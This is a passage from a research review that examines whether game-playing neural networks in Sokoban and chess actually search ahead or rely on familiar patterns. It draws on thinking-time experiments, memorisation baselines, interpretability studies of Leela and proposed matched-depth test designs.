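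The DRC also takes extra time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward, and most of these circles start within the first five moves of a level. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original route for 30 moves or more in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to mainly provide computing time, which a DRC has even when it is given "zero" thinking steps.

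### Longer levels or hasty pushes?

With one extra ply, a full-width search can solve the positions just beyond its old limit and still solve all the easier ones. If thinking time worked the same way, the newly solved levels should be slightly deeper than those solved before, and the network should solve still deeper levels with more time.

Part of the evidence fits a depth-limited search. Levels that the main DRC first solves after extra thinking have longer shortest solutions, on average, than those it solves without extra thinking. But this pattern could arise even if extra thinking helped long levels no more than short ones. Suppose a player solves 90% of short levels and 50% of long ones on each attempt, and there are 100 of each. Its first attempt solves 90 short levels and 50 long ones. A second attempt at the failures, with the same success rates, solves nine short levels and 25 long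 ones. Long levels make up 36% of those solved on the first attempt and 74% of those solved on the second, because more long levels were left to solve.

The smaller DRC is some evidence against this explanation. It also solves more levels with extra thinking time, but the newly solved levels don't have longer solutions than the others. If repeated attempts were enough to produce the pattern, the smaller DRC would probably show it too.

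There is direct evidence that the main DRC pushes boxes too hastily when it has no thinking steps. In levels that it solves only when given six thinking steps, it puts its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one example, it nudges one box and then blocks the path of a third while moving a second towards its target. After six thinking steps, it delivers the second box first, and the rest of the level remains solvable.

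Longer solutions and hasty pushes could both explain the failures. An early push has more time to cause trouble in a long level, and a network that acts before it has worked out the whole route is more likely to make such a push. But a depth-limited search finishes searching to its limit before it moves, so it would make the same mistake even if it had to wait six turns.

More thinking time can also hurt the network, while extra search depth would rarely hurt in a puzzle without an opponent. The network solves one larger level that Taufeeque and colleagues tested with 0 to 16 thinking steps, but not with 32 or more. Another level needs 128 steps. The number of thinking steps a level needs correlates at most weakly with the number of positions A* expands, so different levels are difficult for the network and for A*.

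### How a route forms inside the network

A 2025 study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, helps explain why thinking time matters. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the DRC's internal state, where the network would push each box. The predicted routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, for several boxes at once. In one level, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

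Taufeeque and colleagues then traced the process in the network's weights. Certain parts of the network's state represent pushing a box in a given direction from each square. Each time the layers repeat, they extend a route by a few squares. Negative values spread back along the route from obstacles, which erases routes that lead nowhere. When two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

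In this process, a longer route takes more repetitions to connect a box with a target, so more thinking time should help with longer routes. The network does the same amount of work for each additional stretch of a route, whereas a tree search's work multiplies with each additional push. If there are three reasonable pushes at every turn, a tree search must consider 59,049 lines to look 10 pushes ahead and 177,147 to look 11 ahead.

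Finding a route for a single box is the easy part of Sokoban, though, and an ordinary program can also do it without a large search tree. The hard part is deciding the order in which to move the boxes and keeping them from blocking one another. The route-building mechanism explains how a network can handle solutions of 30 or 40 moves, but not how well the network predicts that one box will trap another.

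Taufeeque and colleagues also found that multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, because longer routes then remained stable. The sharp limit in the zig-zag levels therefore probably came from signals that faded along the route. As in the corridor task, the sharp drop in accuracy was not caused by a search reaching its depth limit.

### Networks that decide how long to compute

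*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) removes the memory between moves. Its network runs one block of layers repeatedly on the current position and stops when its move probabilities barely change, or after 16 loops. All the computation for a move therefore happens at that move, so the amount of computation is easier to compare with the required depth.

When the network went on to solve the level, it used about six loops with one push remaining and more than ten with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, there was no clear relationship between loops and pushes remaining. The network does not seem to step through the solution push by push, since it used only about four extra loops for 18 extra pushes. Positions 19 pushes from the end also usually have more boxes left to place, so the extra loops may be partly due to the number of boxes rather than the solution length.

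Rusch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the pushes of a shortest solution from the network's internal state after different numbers of loops:

| Push in the solution | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

The gains are largest for the next push, and the sixteenth hardly changes. If each loop extended a search a little further, the largest gains should appear at distant pushes. This doesn't rule out better foresight, because the right next push may depend on something that happens much later. Distant pushes may also be harder to predict because a level often has several equally short solutions.

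Limiting the network to four or eight loops substantially lowered its overall success, while a version that always used 16 did as well as the one that set its own number of loops. Rusch and colleagues did not report how the gain from extra loops varied with the number of pushes remaining, which would show whether the four-loop version's failures are concentrated in longer problems. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that networks with more recurrent steps perform better, and that an agent's performance suffers more the longer it acts with less computation, possibly because it reaches situations from which it can't recover. In Sokoban, an irreversible push can create such a situation.

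Memory can partly replace layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) trained Sokoban networks with and without memory at several computing budgets. With memory, performance stopped improving at two to four layers per move. Without it, networks with the largest budget were still improving at 16 layers. A four-layer network with memory started levels with more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and performed almost as well. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a network with memory can plan.

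### Agents with a stated lookahead limit

Some Sokoban agents have an explicit limit on search depth. Thinker, which Chung, Anokhin and Krueger introduced in 2023, learns a model of the game and tries out sequences of moves in it before each real move. Each sequence is at most five steps long. In many positions the player needs more than five steps just to walk to the right box.

Thinker still solves most ordinary Boxoban levels, whose median solution is 30 moves. It can do so because its network also estimates how promising the imagined positions are, which it learned from complete games. A plot of solve rate against solution length would not reveal the five-step limit.

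In tests by Guez and colleagues, a network with a built-in search tree two or three moves deep solved 57% of the unfiltered levels, and one that imagined lines of 15 moves solved 84%. A plain convolutional network with no built-in lookahead solved 92%. The networks differed in many other ways, so these scores do not show that lookahead is harmful, but the depth of the built-in lookahead evidently matters less than what the rest of the network has learned.

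In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent networks on easier chess puzzles from Lichess and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy rose when the networks ran for more iterations than in training, which resembles a search that goes deeper when it has more time. However, the researchers defined hard puzzles by rating, which is only a loose guide to required depth. The additional iterations may have helped the networks settle on an unnatural move without looking further ahead. Knutson and colleagues (2024), who studied similar networks on mazes, argue that they often fail to learn a correct general procedure.

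### The missing comparison

None of these studies plots a Sokoban network's accuracy against that of a depth-limited search on the same levels. The older literature on Sokoban solvers may contain such a plot, but discussions of these networks don't include one. In the closest comparison, Guez and colleagues ran Levin Tree Search, which favors moves to which a network assigns high probability. It solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours, while their best DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The search had no fixed depth, and the hard levels were defined as those another DRC had failed to solve.

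The experiment would be easier in Sokoban than in chess. Four boxes can occupy the 64 inner squares of a Boxoban level in 635,376 ways, so a level has fewer than 40 million positions, counting every place the player could stand. A program can label every one as solvable or lost without relying on an engine's evaluation.

The test positions should come from new unfiltered levels, so that no network's failures affect the choice. Each position should have at least one push that keeps the level solvable and at least one that makes it unsolvable. A search can be certain of a good push if it finds a complete solution, or if it shows that every bad push leads only to dead ends and repeated positions. The position's required depth would be the number of pushes needed for whichever proof takes fewer.

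Full-width searches limited to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pushes would provide the comparison curves. They would use a simple evaluation function based on how many boxes are on targets and how far the boxes are from them. The network would start each position with an empty memory and take 0, 2, 6 or 16 thinking steps before acting. The main measure would be how often its next push keeps the level solvable. The test would also record how many moves the network makes before that push, because walking gives it more time to compute.

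If extra thinking time acts like extra search depth, accuracy should stay about the same on shallow positions and start to drop at a greater depth. If it mainly prevents hasty pushes, accuracy should rise on shallow positions too. Repeated runs with small random changes to the network's state, but no extra time, would show how many levels it gains from another attempt alone. Some levels should also have a second version with a longer corridor but the same choice of pushes. A search limited by the number of pushes would do equally well on both versions, while a network whose internal representations of routes weaken with distance would do worse on the longer one.

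## Pattern familiarity and how to control for it

A program can generate as many new Sokoban levels as needed, but most chess puzzles come from games between people, where similar positions recur. A network may find the right move because the pattern was in its training data, and this can make its accuracy fall faster or more slowly with depth than it otherwise would.

Familiarity makes a network's accuracy fall more slowly with depth when deep problems contain well-known patterns. For example, a network that has trained on hundreds of smothered mates can start one without working out how it ends. Accuracy falls faster when deep problems are rare in training, because the network is less familiar with them. Long mates are rare in this way, with about 143 mate-in-one puzzles on Lichess for every mate in five or more.

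The training labels cause another difficulty. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's searches, so its correct answer to a deep problem may depend on calculation that Stockfish did before training. An endgame tablebase, which lists the result of every position with up to seven pieces, is the extreme case. A program that looks up its moves there can begin a mate dozens of moves long without examining the line, because all the calculation took place when programmers built the table.

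### Copied positions and copied patterns

Ruoss and colleagues checked how many of their test positions also occur in the training data. The overlap was 1.33% of starting positions in their set of 10,000 puzzles and just under 1.41% in the set of 1,000 that they used for smaller experiments. Even if the network solved all 133 repeated positions in the larger set from memory, it still solved 95.3% of the others, compared with 95.4% overall. For test positions from ordinary games, the overlap was 14.7%, and most of these repeated positions came from the opening.

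Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain their results. This is right if memorisation means storing exact positions, but their count of overlap between training and test positions treats two positions as different even if they differ by one irrelevant pawn. Suppose a back-rank mate works the same way whether each of ten other pieces stands on one square or the next. That makes 1,024 different positions with the same solution. A network could train on 500 of them and solve the other 524 by recognising the pattern, and the measured overlap would be zero.

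A smaller experiment suggests that variety in training matters more than repetition. Ruoss and colleagues normally trained on each distinct position equally often. When they instead drew positions as often as they occur in real games, which repeats common openings, a small network's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. This is further evidence against the idea that networks solve puzzles by recalling stored positions, but varied examples could help a network learn general patterns as easily as learn to calculate.

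### Copying the move from the most similar position

A retrieval baseline tests for memory of similar positions, not just identical ones, by finding the training position most similar to the test position and copying its move. Razlighi and colleagues measured similarity by counting the squares on which two boards differ, and searched all the positions in the solutions of their three million training puzzles. They kept puzzles from the same game together when splitting the data, and removed any training puzzle that started from a test position. Only 17 of the 10,000 test positions still occurred in the training solutions, all of them after the starting position.

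The table gives the percentage of first moves found. The image model's scores are for finished pictures, not the more accurate one-step readings. The middle group's scores were calculated from the other scores by subtraction.

| Squares that differ from the nearest training position | All puzzles | 4 or fewer | 5–12 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 10,000 | 763 | 7,480 | 1,757 |
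| Image model | 56.0 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| Copying the nearest position | 18.6 | 52.9 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| Most common move of the 16 nearest | 27.0 | 55.4 | 26.5 | 16.8 |

On near-duplicates, copying does almost as well as the model, so a test of only these puzzles would reveal little about how the model works. Copying scores 44 points lower on the least familiar boards than on near-duplicates, while the model scores only 11.5 points lower. Some of the model's decline may be due to something other than familiarity. A random legal move is right 4.0% of the time on the least familiar boards and 5.5% overall, which suggests that these boards offer more legal moves.

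Extra training data also helps the image model far more than it helps copying. Going from one million to three million puzzles raised the image model's score from 39.9% to 56.0% and the copying score from 15.3% to 18.6%. The larger training run also lasted three times as long, which may account for part of the model's gain.

The image model does more than copy whole boards, but counting the squares that differ is a crude measure of similarity in chess. A back-rank mate depends on the king, the pawns in front of it and an attacking rook or queen. Two positions can share all of these and still differ on 14 other squares. Moving one piece can also change the solution, which helps explain why copying fails on nearly half of the near-duplicates.

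A tougher baseline would compare only the pieces around the king and those attacking it, and would also match the same arrangement shifted one file left or right. A network that barely beat this baseline on deep puzzles might be relying on local patterns. A large lead over this baseline would be better evidence against that explanation than a lead over whole-board copying.

### Mirrored boards

Transforming a position by symmetry can make it less familiar without changing how far ahead the player must look. Razlighi and colleagues applied two such transformations to 2,000 test puzzles. One swaps the colours and flips the board from top to bottom. The other mirrors the board from left to right. The answer changes in the same way as the board, so the new puzzle is equivalent to the old one.

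Swapping colours changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.2 points. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the swap changed the copying scores just as little. The training data contains many puzzles for each side, so a position with swapped colours is about as familiar as the original.

Mirroring is more informative because it puts castled kings on the side of the board where they stand less often. On mirrored positions, the image model lost 1.9 points, while copying the move from the nearest position lost 4.3 and taking the most common move among the 16 nearest lost 6.9. The copying rules lost about a quarter of their overall accuracy, and the image model lost about 3%.

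A mirrored position is exactly equivalent only if neither side can still castle, because mirroring puts the king on the wrong starting square. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a mirror test of language models, this problem affected 349 of 500 pairs. Positions without pawns or castling rights avoid it, and they can also be rotated, since the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a test of this kind with 200,000 pawnless positions, but Leela used search in that test.

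The same test on a searchless network would use up to eight versions of each problem, all with the same required depth, number of legal moves and kind of solution. If accuracy varied more across versions of a deep problem than across versions of a shallow one, the network would probably be relying more on familiarity for deep problems.

### Changing one piece

Razlighi and colleagues also altered each test position by removing one piece or shifting it to an adjacent empty square, leaving the start and end squares of the correct move unchanged. They then used Stockfish 19 to search each new position to depth 18. They kept one group of boards where the original move was still clearly best and another where a different move was now clearly best.

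| | Keeps the move when it is still best | Keeps the move when it is no longer best | Finds the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 82.3% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Copying the nearest position | 36.2% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Most common move of the 16 nearest | 56.5% | 48.1% | 12.5% |

The image model usually drops its move when the move stops working, while the copying rules rarely do. It finds the new best move far more often than a random choice would (5.1%). In the remaining quarter of these cases, it drops the old move but picks the wrong replacement.

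In one puzzle, White can force mate in three by sacrificing a rook on h6, and the model plays the sacrifice. With an extra white bishop on c3, which guards h8, White can instead checkmate immediately by moving the queen to h8, and the model switches to that move. The two boards differ on one square, so a rule that matched whole boards would probably treat them alike.

These results show that the model's choice depends on where individual pieces stand, often in the right way, but not that it searches. An evaluation function that checks which squares the pieces attack can also give a different result when a piece moves. In the bishop example, a one-ply search would find the new checkmate.

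Changes to a position could be sorted by the ply at which they start to matter. Removing a pawn might give the king an escape square on the second ply of a mating line or only on the sixth. The first change would affect the result of a full-width three-ply search, but the second would not unless it also altered the evaluation. Plotting how often a network changes its move as a function of that ply would give an accuracy curve for pairs of nearly identical boards.

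The single-piece test can also distinguish networks with nearly the same puzzle score. After training on one million puzzles, Razlighi and colleagues' video model found 41.7% of first moves, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model trained on the same puzzles as pictures, found 42.0%. When a single-piece change made the original move wrong, the video model still chose that move on 50.5% of boards and the language model on 61.1%.

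### Why unfamiliar boards can be harder

Researchers can also test a network on kinds of positions that they left out of training. Mészáros and colleagues removed boards with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, and boards where one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Together, these made up less than 1% of the data. Their network later completed 54.7% of puzzles with such combinations of pieces and 58.8% of ordinary ones. The gap is just within the margin of error for 1,000 puzzles of each kind, so the network coped well with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, though the tactics in these puzzles may still have been familiar.

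Unfamiliarity seemed to hurt the network more in whole games. It came third in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish at ordinary chess, but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. On Lichess, where it also played people, its rating was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people rely on memorised openings and patterns too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. A comparison with human players can therefore hide how much unfamiliar positions hurt the network.

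Making a position less familiar can also make it harder for other reasons. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on well-known openings, on positions after ten random moves by each side, and on boards with randomly placed pieces. The models did worse as the positions became less familiar, but so did Leela, which searched for up to two seconds per move. Leela's average loss per move ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three groups.

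Leela's network may be less reliable on unusual positions, but random placement also exposes kings and leaves pieces undefended, so a single mistake does more damage. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not fully separate novelty from difficulty. They suggest using rare positions that could arise in a game, matched for material and number of legal moves.

### Separating depth from what comes with it

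Required depth correlates with several other features in Razlighi and colleagues' test set. The puzzles that Stockfish first solves at depth 6 or more are rated higher, and about 30% of them include sacrifices, compared with 9% of the rest. Their first moves also seem less forcing, since the rule of playing a mate, a capture or a check finds far fewer of them. The number of legal moves probably matters less, because a random move is right almost as often on deep puzzles as on shallow ones.

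An invented example shows how familiarity alone can distort a curve. Suppose that a network has these accuracies:

| | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow puzzles | 90% | 50% |
| Deep puzzles | 80% | 40% |

This network scores ten points lower on deep puzzles than on shallow ones in both columns. If 80% of the shallow test puzzles and 20% of the deep ones contain familiar patterns, it scores 82% on shallow puzzles and 48% on deep ones, and depth seems to lower its score by 34 points. If the proportions are reversed, it scores 58% on shallow puzzles and 72% on deep ones, so it seems to be better at looking far ahead.

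A matched design avoids this by pairing each deep puzzle with a shallow one that is similar in other respects. The two should be about equally far from the nearest training position, contain patterns that are about equally common in training, and have similar material and numbers of legal moves. Their first moves should also be of the same kind (a check, a capture or a quiet move, with or without a sacrifice).

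Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network attempts 500 such pairs:

| | Deep puzzle solved | Deep puzzle missed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow puzzle solved | 240 | 90 |
| Shallow puzzle missed | 40 | 130 |

The network solves 66% of the shallow puzzles and 56% of the deep ones. Of the 500 pairs, it solves only the shallow puzzle in 90 and only the deep puzzle in 40, so the estimated effect of depth is (90 − 40)/500, or ten points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the shallow puzzles are all mates in two, a full-width three-ply search would solve every one, so, unlike the network, it could never solve only the deep puzzle in a pair.

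If too few puzzles match closely, a regression can use all of them. For a puzzle with required depth d, the model could be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a<sub>d</sub> + b₁F + b₂L + b₃C + b₄S

Here p is the probability that the network finds the first move, F measures familiarity, and L is the number of legal moves. C is 1 if the first move is a check or capture, S is 1 if it gives up material, and each is 0 otherwise. The regression estimates the b values and a separate constant a<sub>d</sub> for each depth. Separate constants can fit a sudden drop in accuracy at one depth, which a straight line can't. The analysis should also let the effect of familiarity vary with depth, because a known pattern may help more when the solution is long.

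Rating needs more care because depth itself raises it. Including rating in the regression may hide part of the effect of depth, but leaving it out may attribute the effects of other sources of difficulty to depth. Running the analysis both ways would show how much the result depends on this choice.

Another option is to compare moves within the same puzzle, since the end of the solution gets closer while much of the pattern stays the same. In Razlighi and colleagues' puzzles with at least two moves to find, the image model finds 59.9% of first moves and 62.8% of later ones, and the video model finds 61.2% and 66.0%, calculated from the published totals for one-step readings. This suggests a modest effect of distance, but the comparison is imperfect because longer puzzles contribute more of the later moves and neither model trained on these later positions as starting points.

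### Generating new positions

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test for language models, makes chess positions less familiar without scattering the pieces at random. Its generator plays six random moves for each side, then lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker player missed. The generator discards positions where the answer is an obvious capture, such as taking an undefended piece.

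None of the resulting positions appears in any other source, according to Epoch AI, and the random openings should lead to less common pawn structures. But forks, pins and familiar mates can still arise from a strange opening, so these positions reduce familiarity but don't eliminate it. The puzzles are also reasonably hard. Five people, most of them strong club players or better, each tried about 20, and the two best scored 75%.

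The published set has 100 positions, too few for an accuracy curve. Five depth groups of 20 would each have a margin of error of about 22 points at 50% accuracy. The generator found roughly one suitable position in five games, so 10,000 positions would take about 50,000 games. It keeps only positions where a weakened Stockfish went wrong, which causes the same selection problem as labelling depth by an engine's failures. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping every position with a single best move, whether or not the weakened engine found it, and using a different engine for the comparison searches.

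## Shallow puzzles missed despite internal look-ahead

The chess tests described so far look only at the boards a network receives and the moves it outputs. Researchers can also examine the numbers it computes in between. In one of Leela's policy networks, they have found signs of later moves in the solution among these numbers, including on short puzzles that the network gets wrong.

### Signs of the third ply

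The network is a 15-layer transformer, older than BT4. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues guessed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network takes the checkmate into account when it chooses the knight move, the numbers for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until the third ply.

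They tested this with activation patching, in which they ran the network on one board while replacing some of its internal numbers with those from a board that differed by a single pawn or piece. They chose the difference so that the network no longer favoured the original solution but a much weaker network's output barely changed. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third ply's destination lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% probability to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the boards, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

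In this network, attention heads control how much information each square takes from every other square. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third ply's destination back to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues ablated that single connection, meaning they set it to zero to see what changed. The log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, so this is a large effect for one. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the information probably travels by other routes too.

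Their last method was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third ply in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, because a trained network may represent which squares each piece attacks, and a probe could use that to work out that move even if the network did not. Patching and ablation avoid this problem because they change the network's own choice.

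All three results come from selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500. They kept a puzzle only if the Leela network gave every move by the solver at least 50% probability and a tiny network with 390,000 parameters gave each of those moves no more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. The evidence therefore concerns hard puzzles that the Leela network solves and that have essentially one line of play.

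The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture the piece. The signs of look-ahead are weaker in puzzles where the opponent moves elsewhere.

### How far ahead the signs reach

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network to study later moves. Both papers count each ply as a move, so the "seventh move" in Cruz's results is the seventh ply, or the solver's fourth move.

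Patching the fifth ply's destination affected the network's choice in most kinds of five-ply puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was strong when the opponent's second reply captured the piece the solver had just moved, and almost absent when the fifth ply captured the piece the opponent had just moved. For the seventh ply, a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and Cruz concludes that seven plies is near the network's limit.

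The attention head in layer 12 also matters for the fifth and seventh plies. It seems to respond to how the destinations of successive moves are related, whether those moves are the first three plies of the solution or a later three. Reusing one mechanism at several distances looks more like a general procedure than a list of memorised lines.

However, a search also compares the results of different lines, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for that. Cruz did, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disturbing the network's numbers for the third ply of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

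This suggests that the later moves of both lines influence the choice, but it is only weak evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one line makes the other more likely. A network that recognised two patterns separately and never compared their outcomes would behave the same way.

### Solutions found and then dropped

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined which move this network would choose if it stopped after each layer. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the network's output stage. The current version of the paper, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, is much larger.

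The moves read out this way generally get better from layer to layer. In a tournament, the version that stopped at the next-to-last layer had an Elo rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network. But on some puzzles, an intermediate layer gives the right move and a later layer replaces it with a wrong one.

In one such puzzle, White can sacrifice a rook by capturing on g7 with check, then win Black's queen two plies later. After the eleventh layer, the network gives the rook capture a probability of 82.7%. By the last layer, the probability falls to 31.6%, and the network instead moves the king to f1, which leaves White clearly worse.

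The 8,648 missed puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected are all of this kind. Of these, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, so roughly 2,000 of the missed puzzles are mates only three plies deep.

The network could find the right move at an earlier layer without working out the solution. It has many layers at which it could be right by luck, and the early ones seem to favour captures. In the g7 puzzle, the rook capture was already the top choice after the first layer, and another capture was second. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the missed puzzles.

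The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the puzzles it missed. In 85.9% of the 5,597 missed puzzles suitable for patching, patching the third ply's destination square affected the output more than patching 95% of randomly chosen squares did. A probe identified the third ply in up to 79% of missed puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

They also tested whether the network needed this information to favour the right move. They used 2,068 missed puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move was still the top choice at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found stopped the right move from being the top choice in 29.9% of these puzzles. Also cutting a similar connection in another head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the strongest other connection in each head instead had this effect in only 7.5%.

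The network's nearly final choice depended on information about the third ply in a substantial share of these puzzles. In the rest, that information may have influenced the choice of first move by another route, or the network may have ranked the right move first for simpler reasons.

### A preference for safe moves

The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of these missed puzzles, while the network's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3%. Using Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation terms, Sandmann and colleagues found that the last few layers shift probability towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

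To test whether this preference causes the errors, they steered the network, adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state to push it in a chosen direction. They found the direction that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the opposite way at the next-to-last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the missed puzzles, excluding 53 that were also used to choose the strength of the push.

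On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had missed and miss 129 it had solved, raising its score from 88.6% to 92.5%. It fixed 62.4% of the failures in which the network had ranked the solution first at an earlier layer but dropped it by the end, and 34.4% of those in which no layer had ranked the solution first. These figures imply that the network had found and dropped the solution in about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures. They also show that the changed network can solve some puzzles even when the original never ranked the solution first at any layer.

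Part of the recovery probably comes from a general push towards forcing moves, since puzzles tend to reward bold play. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this by steering with many different evaluation terms. The terms most closely tied to captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves tended to recover more of the missed puzzles, but steering against concern for the opponent's threats worked better than this tendency predicted. Whatever the mechanism, steering fixed these errors without adding layers, and further training did the same for some of BT4's errors.

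The preference for safe moves is probably useful in ordinary games. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points even though it changes some correct puzzle answers to wrong ones, and training BT4 only on puzzles made it weaker in games.

Leela's training method would not have rewarded these errors either. The policy network learns to imitate the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the missed puzzles. It favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. They suggest that the network learned the preference from ordinary positions and also applies it to unusual ones where it leads to the wrong move.

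### How little search repairs the errors

The network's value output uses the same 15 layers as its policy. Sandmann and colleagues used it to score the positions after the right move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of the missed puzzles, the position after the right move scored better. In the g7 puzzle, the value output gave White a 99.5% chance of winning after the rook capture and less than 1% after any other move.

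The value output misses most of these wins when it evaluates the puzzle position. Its estimate of the solver's winning chances averages 21.6% before the right move is played and 75.6% after. The policy and value outputs therefore don't contradict each other about the same position. Playing the move makes the win easier to detect, which is how one ply of search helps.

A player that tried every legal move and chose the one with the highest value would solve at most 97.0% of these puzzles. It might solve fewer, because the right move would have to score higher than every alternative, not only the move the policy chose.

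Sandmann and colleagues also let Leela search from each puzzle and counted how often it played the right first move. They limited the number of nodes, or positions, in the search tree. With one node, Leela plays the policy's top choice. The second row shows the results when the policy comes from the next-to-last layer.

| Nodes | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy network | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
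| Policy from the next-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

Searching eight nodes corrects more than half of the errors, though in a typical position that is too few to try every legal move, let alone every three-ply line. Leela needs so few because the full policy still gives the right move a median probability of 15.9%. The search therefore tries the move early, and the value output usually rates it as winning.

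The network's errors on these puzzles are unusually easy to fix, because Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles where the right move had been the network's top choice at some layer. Errors on other puzzles may take far more search to fix. For instance, Leela missed the corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle after searching 60 million positions.

### Why a shallow error need not be a depth error

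Like BT4's errors on short mates, the missed mates in two are inconsistent with a full-width three-ply search. The internal evidence also helps explain why the network misses them.

When a network misses a mate in two, it may have looked only one ply ahead in that position, like a search whose depth varies from puzzle to puzzle. Its moves alone can't rule this out. This explanation is less likely if the network represents the third ply and that information affects its output. It remains possible for some puzzles, because the 85.9% figure covers missed puzzles of all kinds, not just mates in two.

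The errors also differ from the delaying sacrifices of the horizon effect, because the network often avoids giving up material even though the reward comes only two plies later.

This makes accuracy curves harder to interpret, because a network can fail a puzzle in two ways. It may never find the right move, or it may find it and then override it. Let r(d) be the share of puzzles with required depth d in which the network finds the right move at some layer, and o(d) the share of those in which it later chooses another. Its accuracy is then:

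A(d) = r(d) · (1 − o(d))

Two hypothetical networks can have the same solve rates for different reasons. The first finds the right move in 98% of mates in two and 78.4% of mates in four, and overrides 1% of the moves it finds at each length. The second finds the right move in 98% of mates at both lengths, but overrides 1% of those moves in mates in two and 20.8% in mates in four. Both solve 97.0% of mates in two and 77.6% of mates in four, the scores Lin and colleagues measured for BT4. Only the first network is worse at finding the right move in the longer mates.

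Sacrifices are much more common among the deep puzzles in Razlighi and colleagues' test set, which is a good reason to expect more overriding on them. A network that tends to avoid sacrifices would do worse on deep puzzles than on shallow ones even if it could look ahead perfectly.

Plotting the accuracy curve with and without steering would help separate these explanations. If steering raised accuracy mainly on deep puzzles, the preference for safe moves would explain part of the original decline. If the gap between shallow and deep puzzles stayed the same, the decline would need another explanation. Sandmann and colleagues report total gains over puzzles of different lengths, which do not distinguish between these two outcomes.

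It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other networks. Sandmann and colleagues saw solutions appear and then disappear in four more Leela networks of different sizes, but all the patching, ablation and steering results come from one network and a fine-tuned copy of it. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues have a similar design but learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so they may rank moves differently.

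### Learned search or anticipated patterns

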